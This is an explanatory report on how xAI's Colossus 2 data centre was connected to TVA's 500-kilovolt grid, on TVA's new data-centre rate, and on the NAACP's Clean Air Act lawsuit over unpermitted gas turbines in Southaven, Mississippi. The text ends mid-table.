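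2. The builder acquires land and permits for any new line. A line of a mile or two may need only a year, but one that crosses several counties can need five to ten.
3. Manufacturers make the large transformers and circuit breakers to order. Buyers have recently waited two to four years for the biggest ones.
4. Crews build a substation and test the equipment that disconnects it during a fault.
5. The utility makes sure it has enough power plants for the worst hour of the year, with some to spare. New plants are slow to build: TVA expects a 1.5-gigawatt gas plant that it is now planning to open by 2032, according to DiGangi (2026), in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*.

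Colossus 2 was connected to the grid about 20 months after xAI bought the warehouse, and only 101 days after the board's vote. A high-voltage substation takes longer than that to design, order and build, so xAI and TVA must have done most of the work before the vote. It also helped that xAI handled the construction itself and had batteries and turbines that could run the computers when TVA was short of power. TVA also didn't wait for new power plants to match the load. Most of the plants it is planning are still years away, so for now it must supply Colossus 2 mainly from plants it already had.

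### What MLGW could supply

Before the TVA link, MLGW delivered all the grid power that xAI used in Memphis. In August 2026, it was supplying less than 160 megawatts to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, according to a Commercial Appeal report cited by Voltgrid News. Almost all of this probably went to Colossus 1, which has had a 150-megawatt supply since May 2025. If Colossus 1 was using its full 150 megawatts, Colossus 2 was getting less than 10 megawatts, under 1 percent of what it could draw by then. The total also suggests that Colossus 1 was receiving little of the second 150 megawatts that TVA's board approved for it in February.

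### The board's decision of August 20, 2026

TVA's board met in Memphis on August 20 and approved a load of more than 100 megawatts for MZX Tech, the xAI subsidiary that runs the Southaven plant. Dan Pratt of TVA told the Commercial Appeal that MZX Tech would be a direct TVA customer and would pay the data-center rate the board had adopted the same day. Pratt also said xAI would build the transmission lines and transformers. The board did not disclose the other terms.

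TVA's own announcement lists "Approved Load Greater than 100 megawatts" among the board's actions but names no customer (TVA, 2026). That line may not be about xAI, because the Nashville Scene reports that the board also changed its general policy on loads above 100 megawatts. The new policy ties the start of such loads to TVA's available capacity. The link to xAI therefore depends on the Commercial Appeal's reporting, but Pratt's statements are specific enough to establish it.

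The board must vote on any load above 100 megawatts, so "more than 100 megawatts" could describe a request for 110 megawatts or for 1,000. Musk's figure is up to ten times the approved minimum, as Voltgrid News points out, but the two figures don't conflict.

The vote probably never gave TVA's board a real chance to turn xAI away. When the board approved power for Colossus 1 in 2024, TVA's then chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said that TVA had an obligation to serve and that "our answer will always be yes". LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024) reports that Lyash thought TVA's influence lay in setting the timing and conditions. He was speaking about a request from MLGW, so the obligation to a direct customer may differ.

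TVA supplies Colossus 2 directly, as it does some other very large users. MLGW therefore doesn't have to carry a gigawatt through its own network or bear the risk that xAI stops paying, but it earns nothing on the sale.

The Commercial Appeal names MZX Tech as the owner of the 186 acres on Tulane Road, but Measured AI lists the owner as CTC Property, a sister company of MZX Tech. One subsidiary may have transferred the land to the other since the purchase.

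### What TVA has and has not confirmed

On Sunday, November 29, Musk posted, "Connecting @SpaceX Colossus 2 to TVA at half a megavolt!" and added that this "will provide almost a gigawatt of additional power." *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026) reproduces the full post. Musk did not name the line or say when power would flow, and "connecting" could have meant that work was still going on.

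TVA then said that the site was connected, and The Daily Memphian called the connection official the next day. But TVA has not confirmed the voltage or the "almost a gigawatt" figure, or said how much power xAI is taking now.

The size of the link could mean what the line can physically carry, what TVA has agreed to supply, or what the data center draws at a given moment. Musk's figure is most likely the amount TVA has agreed to supply, or a target for it. Utilities often let a large new load increase in steps, and TVA's revised policy would allow that, so the site may not have received the full amount on the first day. The 100-megawatt threshold and Musk's figure are the only public bounds on what TVA has agreed to supply.

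### Why such a load uses a 500-kilovolt line

TVA moves power between its regions on 500-kilovolt lines, which need much less current than its 161-kilovolt lines to carry the same power. The table adds 500 kilovolts to the earlier calculation for the lines from Southaven, again for one gigawatt.

| Voltage | Current in each wire | Circuits needed at 1,000 amps each |
|---|---|---|
| 34.5 kV | 16,700 amps | 17 |
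| 161 kV | 3,600 amps | 4 |
| 500 kV | 1,150 amps | 2 |

One 500-kilovolt line can easily carry the amount of power Musk gave. Each phase usually has a bundle of two to four wires that together can carry about 3,000 amps, which gives the line a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts over a short distance, though this doesn't show how much power TVA has agreed to sell.

A 500-kilovolt line also loses about a tenth as much energy to heat as a 161-kilovolt line with the same wires. Over a few miles, this difference matters less than the risk of overloading the local network. The 161-kilovolt lines around Memphis already carry power for other customers, and an extra gigawatt could overload some of them whenever a neighboring line failed. Connecting directly to the 500-kilovolt network avoids most of that risk. It also makes the voltage less sensitive to swings in the computers' demand, because more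 generators support the grid at that point.

The disadvantage is that one fault can cut off the whole supply. TVA can manage the loss of a gigawatt of load because it belongs to a grid that covers most of the eastern United States, but xAI's batteries and turbines would have to take over at once. A second line would reduce this risk, but no source says whether xAI has built one.

### The rate for data centers

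TVA used to charge data centers as manufacturers. On October 1, 2026, it moved them into a separate class, with four categories that depend on how much power the customer has contracted for. 256 Today's *TVA board approves higher power rates for data centers* gives the two main terms:

- Bills will rise by about 10 percent on average, in stages over three fiscal years.
- New or expanding data centers with loads above 5 megawatts also pay a "capacity commitment charge" of about $1.5 million per megawatt, spread over three to five years.

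Techstrong IT reports that the three-year transition is for existing customers. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *TVA's Data Center Rate* (2026) says the transition also covers "in-flight" data centers, those already in the process of connecting. Colossus 2 may have qualified, because the board approved its load on the same day as the rate.

Alabama Daily News quotes TVA's finance chief, Tom Rice, as saying the capacity charge covers the "incremental capacity cost the data center rate alone does not cover". In other words, TVA does not expect a 10 percent increase alone to pay for the new power plants.

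For a load the size of Colossus 2's, the capacity charge is much larger than the 10 percent increase. At $66 per megawatt-hour, the grid price in Modo Energy's comparison, a gigawatt used all year costs about $580 million, so the 10 percent increase adds $58 million a year. The capacity charge on a gigawatt is about $1.5 billion, or $300 million to $500 million a year while xAI is paying it. Even the full charge is only about seven weeks of revenue for a gigawatt data center, by Cleanview's estimate, so it is unlikely to slow xAI down.

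| Cost | Who pays | Published detail |
|---|---|---|
| Lines and transformers for the site | xAI, at least at first | No amount |
| Electricity | xAI, at the data-center rate | About 10 percent above the old rate |
| New generating capacity | xAI in part, through the capacity charge | About $1.5 million per megawatt |
| The rest of TVA's building program | All TVA customers, over decades | No breakdown by type of customer |

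xAI may not bear the cost of the Colossus 2 substation in the end. At Colossus 1, it built a $35 million substation and is recovering the cost through credits on its bill. Nobody has said whether the Colossus 2 agreement includes similar credits. If it does, TVA will eventually bear that cost. The company has accepted a much larger bill in Arizona, where Voltgrid News reports that SpaceX says it would pay for $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for a planned 6-gigawatt data center.

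In November, TVA announced a $1.7 billion data center deal under its new tariff. Neither DiGangi's report nor any other source identifies the customer as xAI. TVA has other large data center customers, including Google and Meta, so the $1.7 billion should not be counted as money from Colossus 2.

### When TVA can ask xAI to use less

The clearest curtailment terms are from Colossus 1. Lyash said in 2024 that xAI had committed to install Megapacks and to show that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA. Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, cites an unnamed person familiar with the company's thinking, who said that xAI planned to be fully interruptible and would stop using grid power if the grid was under stress.

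Colossus 2 must reportedly be able to stop drawing power from TVA's system for up to four hours. The value of this arrangement to TVA depends on how much notice xAI gets, how many times a year TVA can call on it, and what xAI pays if it refuses, but these terms are unknown because the contract is not public. Utilities commonly give a discount to customers that agree to be interrupted, and xAI may be getting one.

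Curtailment is useful because TVA has to build enough power plants to meet demand in a few extreme hours each year. If a gigawatt customer reliably stops drawing power in those hours, TVA can serve it the rest of the time from plants that would otherwise be partly idle. Four hours of curtailment would cover many summer peaks but not the worst winter ones. During a severe freeze on December 24, 2022, TVA ordered local utilities to cut demand for more than five hours.

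The think tank ThinkTennessee (2026) wants TVA to make flexible load programs standard for large data centers. It also recommends that these data centers pay for the transmission and distribution equipment they need, which is roughly what Pratt described for Colossus 2.

### Does the new rate protect households?

A large new customer can lower other customers' bills if existing plants can supply it and it pays more than the cost of the fuel, because the extra money covers part of the utility's fixed costs. Bills can rise if the utility must build new plants that cost more than its old ones and spreads that cost across all customers.

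Suppose a utility has 30 gigawatts of plants that cost $100,000 per megawatt a year, and it adds one gigawatt at $200,000 per megawatt for a data center. If the data center pays the old average price plus 10 percent, it covers $110 million of the $200 million annual cost of its supply. The other customers pay the remaining $90 million, which raises their capacity costs by 3 percent. To protect them completely, the utility has to charge the data center the full $200 million.

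TVA says its new rate does protect them. The board left residential rates unchanged in August, and its chair, Mitch Graves, said it was making sure families and small businesses "aren't left carrying the cost." TVA also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge in July, though Glasgow News 1's *Tennessee Valley Authority signs Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) notes that the pledge is non-binding.

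TVA's accounts provide the best evidence for its side. Data center sales drove a $220 million rise in its net income, to $965 million, over the first nine months of the fiscal year (DiGangi, 2026, *Data center power sales drive $220M increase in TVA’s net income*). TVA has no shareholders, so it can put this money toward construction or debt. The result suggests that data centers were paying more than it cost to supply them even before the new rate. But it reflects a system that still consists mostly of older plants, and the cost of the new ones will reach customers' bills later.

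Critics object first to the secrecy. *Will utility bills rise from data centers?* (Eggers, 2026) reports that a TVA official showed the board a single slide about the change, and the board approved it without asking any questions. But according to 256 Today, one director asked Rice to highlight TVA's support for the pledge. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which wants a moratorium on data center development, points out that TVA has published neither the rate schedule nor a study of what it costs to serve data centers. The group also asks whether customers must buy a minimum amount of power, and what they owe if they leave early.

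This criticism is largely right. TVA may well have done the calculation, but nobody outside TVA can check it, and no state commission will demand the figures because TVA's board is also its regulator. The alliance's director, Stephen Smith, is less convincing when he argues that "only" 10 percent more is no guarantee. His comment, quoted in Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026), leaves out the capacity charge. For a gigawatt customer, that charge is five to nine times as large as the extra 10 percent each year while it lasts.

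TVA's budget allows a rough check on whether that charge is enough. TVA plans to spend more than $13 billion through fiscal 2029, including over $1 billion a year on its existing plants and lines, which leaves about $10 billion. If all of that goes to the 4,120 megawatts under construction, the cost is about $2.4 million per megawatt. If it also covers the 3,000 megawatts TVA is evaluating, the cost is about $1.4 million per megawatt. A charge of $1.5 million per megawatt would pay for between about 60 percent and all of the new capacity. The estimate is crude because it leaves out money TVA has already spent and includes new transmission lines.

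At the higher cost, regular bills would have to cover the remaining $900 million or so for a gigawatt of capacity. Repaying that over 20 years at 5 percent interest would take $72 million a year, a modest part of an annual power bill of more than $600 million. A data center that stayed for 20 years could easily pay it. If it closed after five years, about $750 million would still be owed, and without an exit fee TVA would have to recover that from other customers.

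TVA could probably find other buyers for the power if only one data center closed, because demand in the region is growing. The greater danger is a general slump in AI that closes several at once. Utilities usually protect against this with contract minimums and exit fees, which are among the terms TVA has not published.

### New gas plants and delayed coal closures

TVA's construction plans grew during 2026. In February, it was pursuing 6.2 gigawatts of new generation, including 3.7 already under construction, according to Energy Central's *TVA pursues 6.2 GW of new generation, citing data centers, population growth*. By August, the total under construction or evaluation was 7.1 gigawatts. The board also adopted a long-range plan with a projected need for 11 to 32 gigawatts of additional capacity by 2040.

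Much of this will burn gas. TVA is considering up to 26 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in its plan (DiGangi, 2026). Eggers found that it intends to build or expand more than a dozen gas plants by 2031. In 2024, when TVA approved power for Colossus 1, it still wanted to raise its solar capacity from 4 to 10 gigawatts by 2035 (West Kentucky Star, *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*). The 2026 plan drops most of TVA's planned solar investment and all of its planned wind investment, according to Smoky Mountain News.

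New nuclear plants will not supply power for some time. TVA has a construction permit for a small reactor at its Clinch River site but has not decided whether to build it. A separate agreement covers up to 6 gigawatts of small reactors planned for the next decade, according to Utility Dive.

Data centers are the main reason TVA expects demand to grow, but they are still a minority of its load. Axios' *TVA pledges to tackle "electric rate fairness" as data center demand surges* (2026) reports that they used 18 percent of TVA's industrial power in 2025 and that TVA expects their demand to double by 2030. Six years ago, their share was about 1 percent, according to the head of Huntsville's utility. Smoky Mountain News puts data centers at 10 percent of TVA's whole load, but that figure and the 18 percent could both be right only if industry used more than half of TVA's electricity. The 18 percent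 figure is safer because it comes from TVA.

TVA forecast in February that load would grow by about 2 percent a year for five years. If peak demand grows at that rate, it will rise by about 700 megawatts a year, so Musk's figure of one gigawatt for Colossus 2 equals nearly a year and a half of growth for the whole region. TVA said in June that demand was already rising faster than its main forecast.

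Data centers are only part of the reason for the new gas plants. Two of those under construction in February, 1.5 gigawatts each, were meant to replace coal units that TVA planned to retire. TVA has since dropped its promise to close its four remaining coal plants soon. If the coal units keep running, the 3 gigawatts of gas will be extra supply that TVA can use for data centers and other new demand.

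The decision to keep coal was partly political. TVA's board had been due to vote on switching the Cumberland plant in Tennessee from coal to gas, but President Trump replaced much of the board, and the new members voted to keep burning coal there. Board members say they need the coal plants to serve growing demand reliably. TVA estimates that keeping Cumberland open will probably cost more than $730 million, Smoky Mountain News reports. Data centers gave the board a practical reason to keep coal, but no source shows that TVA kept a particular unit open for xAI.

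### Does the grid link replace the turbines?

No published commitment requires xAI to remove any turbines in return for the TVA connection. Musk described the gigawatt as "additional power", and Voltgrid News also expects the link to operate alongside the Southaven plant, whose permanent turbines have their own state permit.

xAI removed temporary turbines at Colossus 1 as grid power arrived, which is some reason to expect it to do the same at Colossus 2. Returning rented turbines would also save xAI the rent.

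xAI would save little or nothing by turning off its permanent turbines unless gas becomes much more expensive or TVA's price is far below Modo's. Once xAI has paid for a turbine, the main cost of running it is gas, about $39 per megawatt-hour at an illustrative price of $4 per million Btu. Grid power at Modo's price plus 10 percent costs about $73 per megawatt-hour, although part of a large customer's bill is a fixed charge that it owes regardless of how much power it uses.

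The site's growth could also keep the temporary turbines in Southaven longer. The 1,000 megawatts from TVA and 1,200 megawatts from the full set of permanent turbines would cover the 1,680 megawatts the facility could draw in October, with about 30 percent to spare. But the projected peak for early 2027 is about 200 megawatts more than the two sources could supply together.

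## Was it legal to run the temporary turbines without air permits?

It was probably not legal. Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, told xAI in July 2025 that a trailer-mounted turbine needed no air permit if it stayed for less than a year. On October 30, 2026, a federal judge rejected that view in the NAACP's lawsuit against the company and ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's rules. The judge has not decided whether xAI must pay penalties or shut the turbines down, and a higher court could still disagree with her.

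### Who needs an air permit

The Clean Air Act regulates *stationary sources* and *mobile sources* of pollution differently. Owners of stationary sources, such as power plants and refineries, need permits for the site. Manufacturers of mobile sources, such as cars, trucks and bulldozers, generally have to show that an engine model meets federal emission limits before they sell it, and the buyer can then use it without an air permit.

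States issue most air permits. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for common pollutants in outdoor air, and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce the state's rules.

The strictest permits are for major sources. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) explains that a plant like the one in Southaven is a *major source* if it could emit at least 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as NOx. The threshold is 100 tons for some industries, including large steam-electric plants, but the Southaven turbines have no steam system. A plant's potential emissions are the amount it would emit if it ran at full output all year, unless an enforceable limit holds it below that. A separate threshold of 10 tons a year applies to each of the most toxic pollutants.

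The area around Southaven officially meets federal air standards. In such places, the owner of a major source must get a permit before construction starts:

1. The owner states how much the plant could emit.
2. Computer modeling has to show that these emissions would not push pollution in the surrounding air above federal limits.
3. The state sets emission limits based on the "best available control technology", meaning the largest reduction it considers achievable after weighing cost and energy use.
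4. The public can read the application and comment on it.
5. The state approves or rejects the application, by law within a year of receiving a complete one.

Smaller stationary sources also need a construction permit in Mississippi, unless they fit one of 15 exemptions. These cover recreational heaters, equipment for preparing food, and mobile sources, among others, but there is no exemption for temporary sources.

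The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of NOx a year, nearly seven times the threshold for a major source, and about 19 tons of formaldehyde, almost twice the limit for a single toxic pollutant.

The NOx estimate averages 63 tons per turbine, so it would take four average turbines to make a major source. EPA combines the emissions of equipment that is on the same or adjacent land, serves the same industry and is under common control. The 27 turbines meet that test, so xAI needed a major-source permit unless the turbines did not count as stationary sources.

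### The exemption for nonroad engines

A *nonroad engine* is an internal combustion engine that powers something other than a road vehicle or an aircraft, such as a bulldozer, lawnmower or portable generator. The Clean Air Act excludes nonroad engines from its definition of a stationary source, so a contractor can tow a diesel generator to a building site without first applying for a major-source permit.

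EPA's definition covers equipment that propels itself, equipment that moves while it works, and portable equipment. The Southaven turbines could only be in the last group. Wheels or a trailer are evidence that an engine is portable, but a portable engine still doesn't qualify in either of these cases:

- It stays in one location for more than 12 consecutive months. If the owner replaces it with another engine that does the same job, the time of both counts, so swapping machines does not restart the clock.
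- It is subject to a federal emission standard for new stationary sources, which EPA issues under section 111 of the Act.

The second condition comes from the Act itself, though Congress worded it badly. Read literally, the Act defines an engine as nonroad if it is not in a motor vehicle *or* if no section 111 standard applies to it. Almost every power plant engine would then qualify because it is not in a vehicle. EPA's regulation avoids this absurd result by excluding engines regulated under section 111.

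The exclusion also prevents a gap in the law. A portable diesel generator doesn't need a site permit, but its manufacturer has to meet EPA's limits for nonroad engines, which apply to piston engines. If a large gas turbine on land counted as a nonroad engine, neither the permit system nor the manufacturing standards would limit its emissions.

### The precedent in Memphis

xAI had already used a similar exemption at Colossus 1. The Shelby County Health Department took the position that portable turbines could run there for up to 364 days without a permit. SELC's lawyers answered that no such exemption existed for turbines.

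On July 2, 2025, about a year after the first turbines arrived, the county granted a permit for 15 of them. It published a "Nonroad Engine Decision" alongside the permit, according to a timeline in *Primary documents*, an anonymous wiki. Two weeks later, the NAACP and the environmental group Young, Gifted & Green appealed to the local air pollution board.

The county had classified the site as a minor source. Opponents thought it was clearly a major one, and *Permit for xAI’s data center blatantly violates Clean Air Act, NAACP says* gives their estimate of at least 900 tons of emissions a year from the permitted turbines. A large plant can qualify as a minor source if its permit caps emissions below the major-source threshold, so the dispute was partly about whether the county's limits were enforceable.

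The Memphis case has little legal weight in Mississippi, because one county's interpretation does not bind another state or a federal court. It mattered more in practice, because xAI had run turbines for about a year before receiving a permit and was about to ask for similar treatment a few miles away.

### How MDEQ exempted the turbines

xAI's vice president of operations, Brent Mayo, described the company's plans for Southaven to MDEQ on July 25, 2025. The agency replied four days later that the turbines would be exempt. The first three were on site by August 1, a week after Mayo's email.

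MDEQ knew the plant would be large. In emails attached to the NAACP's complaint, xAI's consultant told the agency in August that the company planned 16 turbines. The number rose to 17 and then 18 in September, and to 27 in December. The consultant said the first 18 would have a total capacity of 400.5 megawatts.

Of the 27 turbines, 14 were SMT-130s, the model Shelby County had just permitted. Each is rated at 13 megawatts, according to the complaint. Most of the others were TM2500s, trailer-mounted turbines derived from a jet engine and rated at 22 to 25 megawatts. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues took seven turbines to be 35-megawatt units, but those were probably smaller, because the consultant listed exactly seven SMT-130s that month.

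The argument for the exemption goes like this:

1. Mississippi does not require construction permits for mobile sources.
2. Each turbine is on a trailer, so it is portable and therefore mobile.
3. Each turbine will stay for less than 12 months, so it is also temporary.
4. The exemption applies to each turbine separately, however many there are.
5. None of the turbines needs a permit.

MDEQ has held to this position. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* quotes a letter in which Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, repeats the agency's conclusion that the turbines are "mobile sources". The 12-month limit probably comes from the federal definition of a nonroad engine, because Mississippi's own list of exemptions has no such limit.

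### Why the NAACP says the plant needed a permit

The NAACP's argument starts from how the turbines operate:

1. A turbine is stationary if it does not move under its own power, or need to be moved, while it works. A trailer doesn't change that.
2. Federal emission standards under section 111 apply to stationary turbines above a certain size, and all 27 are above it.
3. An engine subject to those standards cannot be a nonroad engine.
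4. The turbines are on one site under common control, so their emissions count together.
5. The total is well over 250 tons of NOx a year, so the plant is a major source.
6. MDEQ cannot waive a permit that federal law requires.

The turbines easily meet the size condition. The federal standard applies to turbines that burn at least 10 million Btu of fuel an hour, enough to generate about 1 megawatt at 35 percent efficiency. At that efficiency, even a 13-megawatt SMT-130 burns about 127 million Btu an hour.

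The complaint also describes xAI pouring concrete pads and installing gas lines, power lines and at least ten transformers at the site. The exhaust stacks on the SMT-130s are at least three stories tall. The plaintiffs say each turbine is 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a summary of the case by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

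These details matter less than the plaintiffs suggest, though they do make "mobile" sound like the wrong word. A rental company can move a 200,000-pound turbine, and Solaris's business depends on doing so. The complaint also goes too far in describing mobile sources as things that operate while in motion. A towed diesel generator is stationary while it runs, and it can still be a nonroad engine. MDEQ was therefore right that a machine on a trailer can sometimes run without an air permit.

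The exemption fails because section 111 applies to these turbines, and MDEQ's argument does not overcome that. Calling the turbines temporary doesn't fix the problem either, because Mississippi's EPA-approved plan does not exempt temporary sources and a letter cannot amend it. Even a state permit does not protect its holder from liability for violating other air rules, so an informal letter is unlikely to offer more protection.

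MDEQ later weakened its own argument. In July 2026, it let the company keep some turbines for another five months because the permanent ones were late, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026). If those included the first turbines to arrive, the first ones could stay for about 17 months in total, until around the end of 2026. Under EPA's definition, a portable engine is no longer a nonroad engine after 12 months, even if no section 111 standard applies to it.

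### EPA's January 2026 turbine rule

In January 2026, EPA issued new section 111 standards for stationary turbines. Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP, describes this in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* as a ruling that turbines like xAI's need permits before they can run. Press accounts described the rule similarly.

The rule limits the pollution that turbines can emit. It affects permits indirectly, because a turbine subject to the standard cannot be a nonroad engine, so its owner cannot use the permit exemption for nonroad engines. The rule does not issue permits or determine which plants need them, and it was not a ruling on whether xAI had broken the law.

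EPA's rule for stationary turbines undermines the idea that a short stay makes a turbine mobile. The rule has a separate category, with its own emission limits, for temporary turbines that stay in one place for up to 24 months. If every portable turbine that stayed for less than a year were a nonroad engine, much of this category would be pointless.

But the permit requirement predates the rule. xAI already had 27 turbines on site by early January, and whether it was legal to install them depends on the older rules. EPA's previous turbine standard, from 2006, defined a stationary turbine in nearly the same way as the NAACP does now, and added that the turbine "may, however, be mounted on a vehicle for portability." That standard still applies to turbines built before the new rule's December 2024 cutoff, which may include many rented turbines.

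xAI could therefore have known in July 2025 that the exemption was doubtful. It did have a state agency's written assurance, which is a reasonable thing for a company to rely on at first. By February 2026, it also had a formal notice from the NAACP explaining why that assurance was wrong, and it went on to add dozens more turbines.

### What xAI avoided by not getting a permit

A permit would have required a decision on the best available controls for every turbine. Without that review, xAI chose the controls itself, although its consultant reported them to MDEQ.

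The SMT-130s have *selective catalytic reduction*, which adds ammonia or a similar chemical to the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst, turning most of the NOx into nitrogen and water. The 12 TM2500s and one other turbine have only water injection, which cools the flame so that less NOx forms. This usually reduces NOx less than a catalyst does. A state might have required catalytic controls on all 27 turbines or decided that they were impractical on rented machines, but the review would have settled this before the turbines ran.

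xAI also avoided the wait. If it had applied in July 2025, the public comment period and air modeling would have come first, and MDEQ could have taken up to a year to decide. Colossus 2 came online in January 2026.

### The NAACP's lawsuit

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens and groups sue polluters, including for operating without a required permit. For most claims, they first have to give the company, the state and EPA 60 days' notice. During that time, EPA or the state can block the private suit by filing its own and pursuing it diligently.

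The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026. Neither government sued, and the NAACP filed suit on April 14, 60 days later. It asked the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, require better pollution controls and impose penalties.

The complaint covers 27 turbines because that is how many the plaintiffs could see. Their satellite images show at least 27 in February, March and early April, which supports xAI's January statement that it was running 27. Later records put the temporary fleet at 59 and then 69, so most of the growth came around the time the suit was filed or later.

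On May 6, the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continues. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* says xAI had responded to the allegations by adding more turbines.

xAI asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that the turbines were mobile and exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue under the Act, and that private suits of this kind were unconstitutional. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) summarizes these arguments. It also notes that some coverage of the case gives a count of 35 turbines. That number probably refers to Colossus 1, where SELC had counted about 35 in 2025.

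### The Justice Department's attempt to end the case

On June 15, the Justice Department asked to join the suit as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. It wanted the dismissal to be "with prejudice", so that the NAACP could not bring the same claims again. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice made roughly this argument:

1. The Clean Air Act gives the government a right to intervene in any citizen suit.
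2. The Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, which includes deciding when not to.
3. The NAACP is using that power on the government's behalf, because the penalties it seeks would go to the US Treasury.
4. The right to intervene must therefore include the right to end the suit.

The first point is largely correct, but the Act gives the right to the EPA administrator. In July, the department added the administrator, Lee Zeldin, to its request, correcting an apparent mistake, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

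The last step is much weaker. Congress already lets the government block a citizen suit by bringing its own case. That requirement would mean little if the government could end the suit without acting against the polluter. The False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government, expressly allows the government to dismiss those suits. The Justice Department cites a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court upheld such a dismissal, but the Clean Air Act has no similar provision.

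The department's constitutional concern is more serious. A private group that doesn't answer to voters could shut down a power plant that elected officials want to keep open. But an elected Congress gave citizens the right to sue, and Congress can change the law if the results are bad.

### The Pentagon's declaration about Grok

The government supported its motion with a Pentagon declaration that the military depends on Grok. A later Justice Department filing quotes the declaration and calls Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". According to the declaration, Grok enabled US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) identifies the conflict as the war with Iran.

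Supplying power for military use has almost no bearing on whether the turbines needed permits, because the use doesn't change their emissions. The Clean Air Act has some national-security exemptions, but they cover toxic-pollutant standards and federal facilities, not a private company's construction permit.

The declaration is more relevant to whether the court should shut the turbines down. Judges consider the public interest before they issue an injunction, and a sudden loss of military software could be a strong reason to deny one. The public quotations do not establish that a shutdown would cause such a loss, because they show that the military uses Grok but not that the military's version runs at Colossus 2, which xAI uses for training and partly rents to other companies.

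The risk is also smaller than it was in June, when turbines were the site's main source of power, because Colossus 2 now has its grid connection and some permitted turbines. A court could also give xAI several weeks to phase out the temporary turbines.

### The rulings so far

By September, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi had not ruled on the government's motion. The government treated the delay as a denial and appealed on September 18. xAI supported the government's request to pause the case, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, denied it. The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026) reports that Brown later called the appeal premature.

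Brown ruled on October 19 that EPA could join the case but could not end it. Lin reports that she wrote that Congress wanted citizens to be able to sue a polluter if neither EPA nor the state acted.

The government tried again four days later with a claim against the NAACP. It asked Brown to declare that the suit cannot continue over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). The claim largely repeats the argument Brown had just rejected, so its main purpose may be to preserve the issue for appeal. In the filing, the government cites MDEQ's view that the turbines need no permits but does not answer the NAACP's allegations about them.

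On October 30, Brown rejected all of xAI's arguments for dismissal. She acknowledged that MDEQ had "fairly notified" the company of its position on permits but held that the court did not have to follow that position, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). She found that the plant is not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts.

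She also rejected the claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional. In her view, the plaintiffs are suing on their own behalf over harm they suffered and are not using the government's power. A penalty paid to the Treasury can help the plant's neighbors by deterring the company from polluting again. The Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in 2000.

No later ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026.

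| Request | Made by | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the suit because the government objects | Justice Department, June 15 | Denied October 19 |
| Pause the case during the government's appeal | Justice Department, with xAI's support | Denied by the Fifth Circuit |
| Dismiss the suit because the turbines are exempt and citizen suits are unconstitutional | xAI, June | Denied October 30 |
| Declare that the suit cannot continue over the government's objection | Justice Department, October 23 | Pending |
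| Stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continues | NAACP, May 6 | Pending |
| Find xAI liable, require permits and controls, and impose penalties | NAACP, April 14 | Pending |

### What xAI could still lose

At the stage of the October 30 ruling, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling did not find that xAI broke the law. The main dispute in this case, though, was over the law. xAI would find it hard to contest the basic facts because its own consultant told MDEQ which turbines were on site and when they arrived. The company can still challenge the emissions estimates or the harm that NAACP members describe, and it can appeal.

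The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted one violation from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines were on site, to the October 30 ruling, the maximum would be about $57 million, which is less than Anthropic pays xAI in rent for a day and a half.

The total could be much larger if the court counted several violations at once. At the extreme, counting each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation for the whole period would give about $1.5 billion, although some of them arrived months after August. Courts often impose far less than the maximum. They consider a company's good faith, and MDEQ's letter should help xAI there. They also consider the money the company saved or earned by not complying, which could count heavily against xAI.

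When the turbines were xAI's main source of power, an injunction would probably have hurt it more than a fine. The TVA connection has reduced that threat. MDEQ's five-month extension should run out around the end of 2026, and if xAI removes the temporary turbines by then, the court may have little left to shut down. The case would probably continue, because the NAACP can still seek penalties for the months when the turbines ran.

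## What does the permit for the permanent plant allow, and why was it granted?

The permit lets xAI build 41 gas turbines in Southaven, with a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts, and requires catalysts that remove most of the NOx from their exhaust. Mississippi's permit board granted it in March 2026, after MDEQ's staff concluded that the plant would not push local air pollution above federal limits. Opponents appealed, and the board upheld its decision in November. The permit does not cover the temporary turbines, but a separate agreement lets 42 of them stay into 2027.

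### What xAI may build and emit

*Public hearing set for proposed gas-fired power plant related to xAI*, an article in Desoto County News, lists the three models in the application. The capacities in the table are approximate.

| Model | Type | Number | Capacity each | Total |
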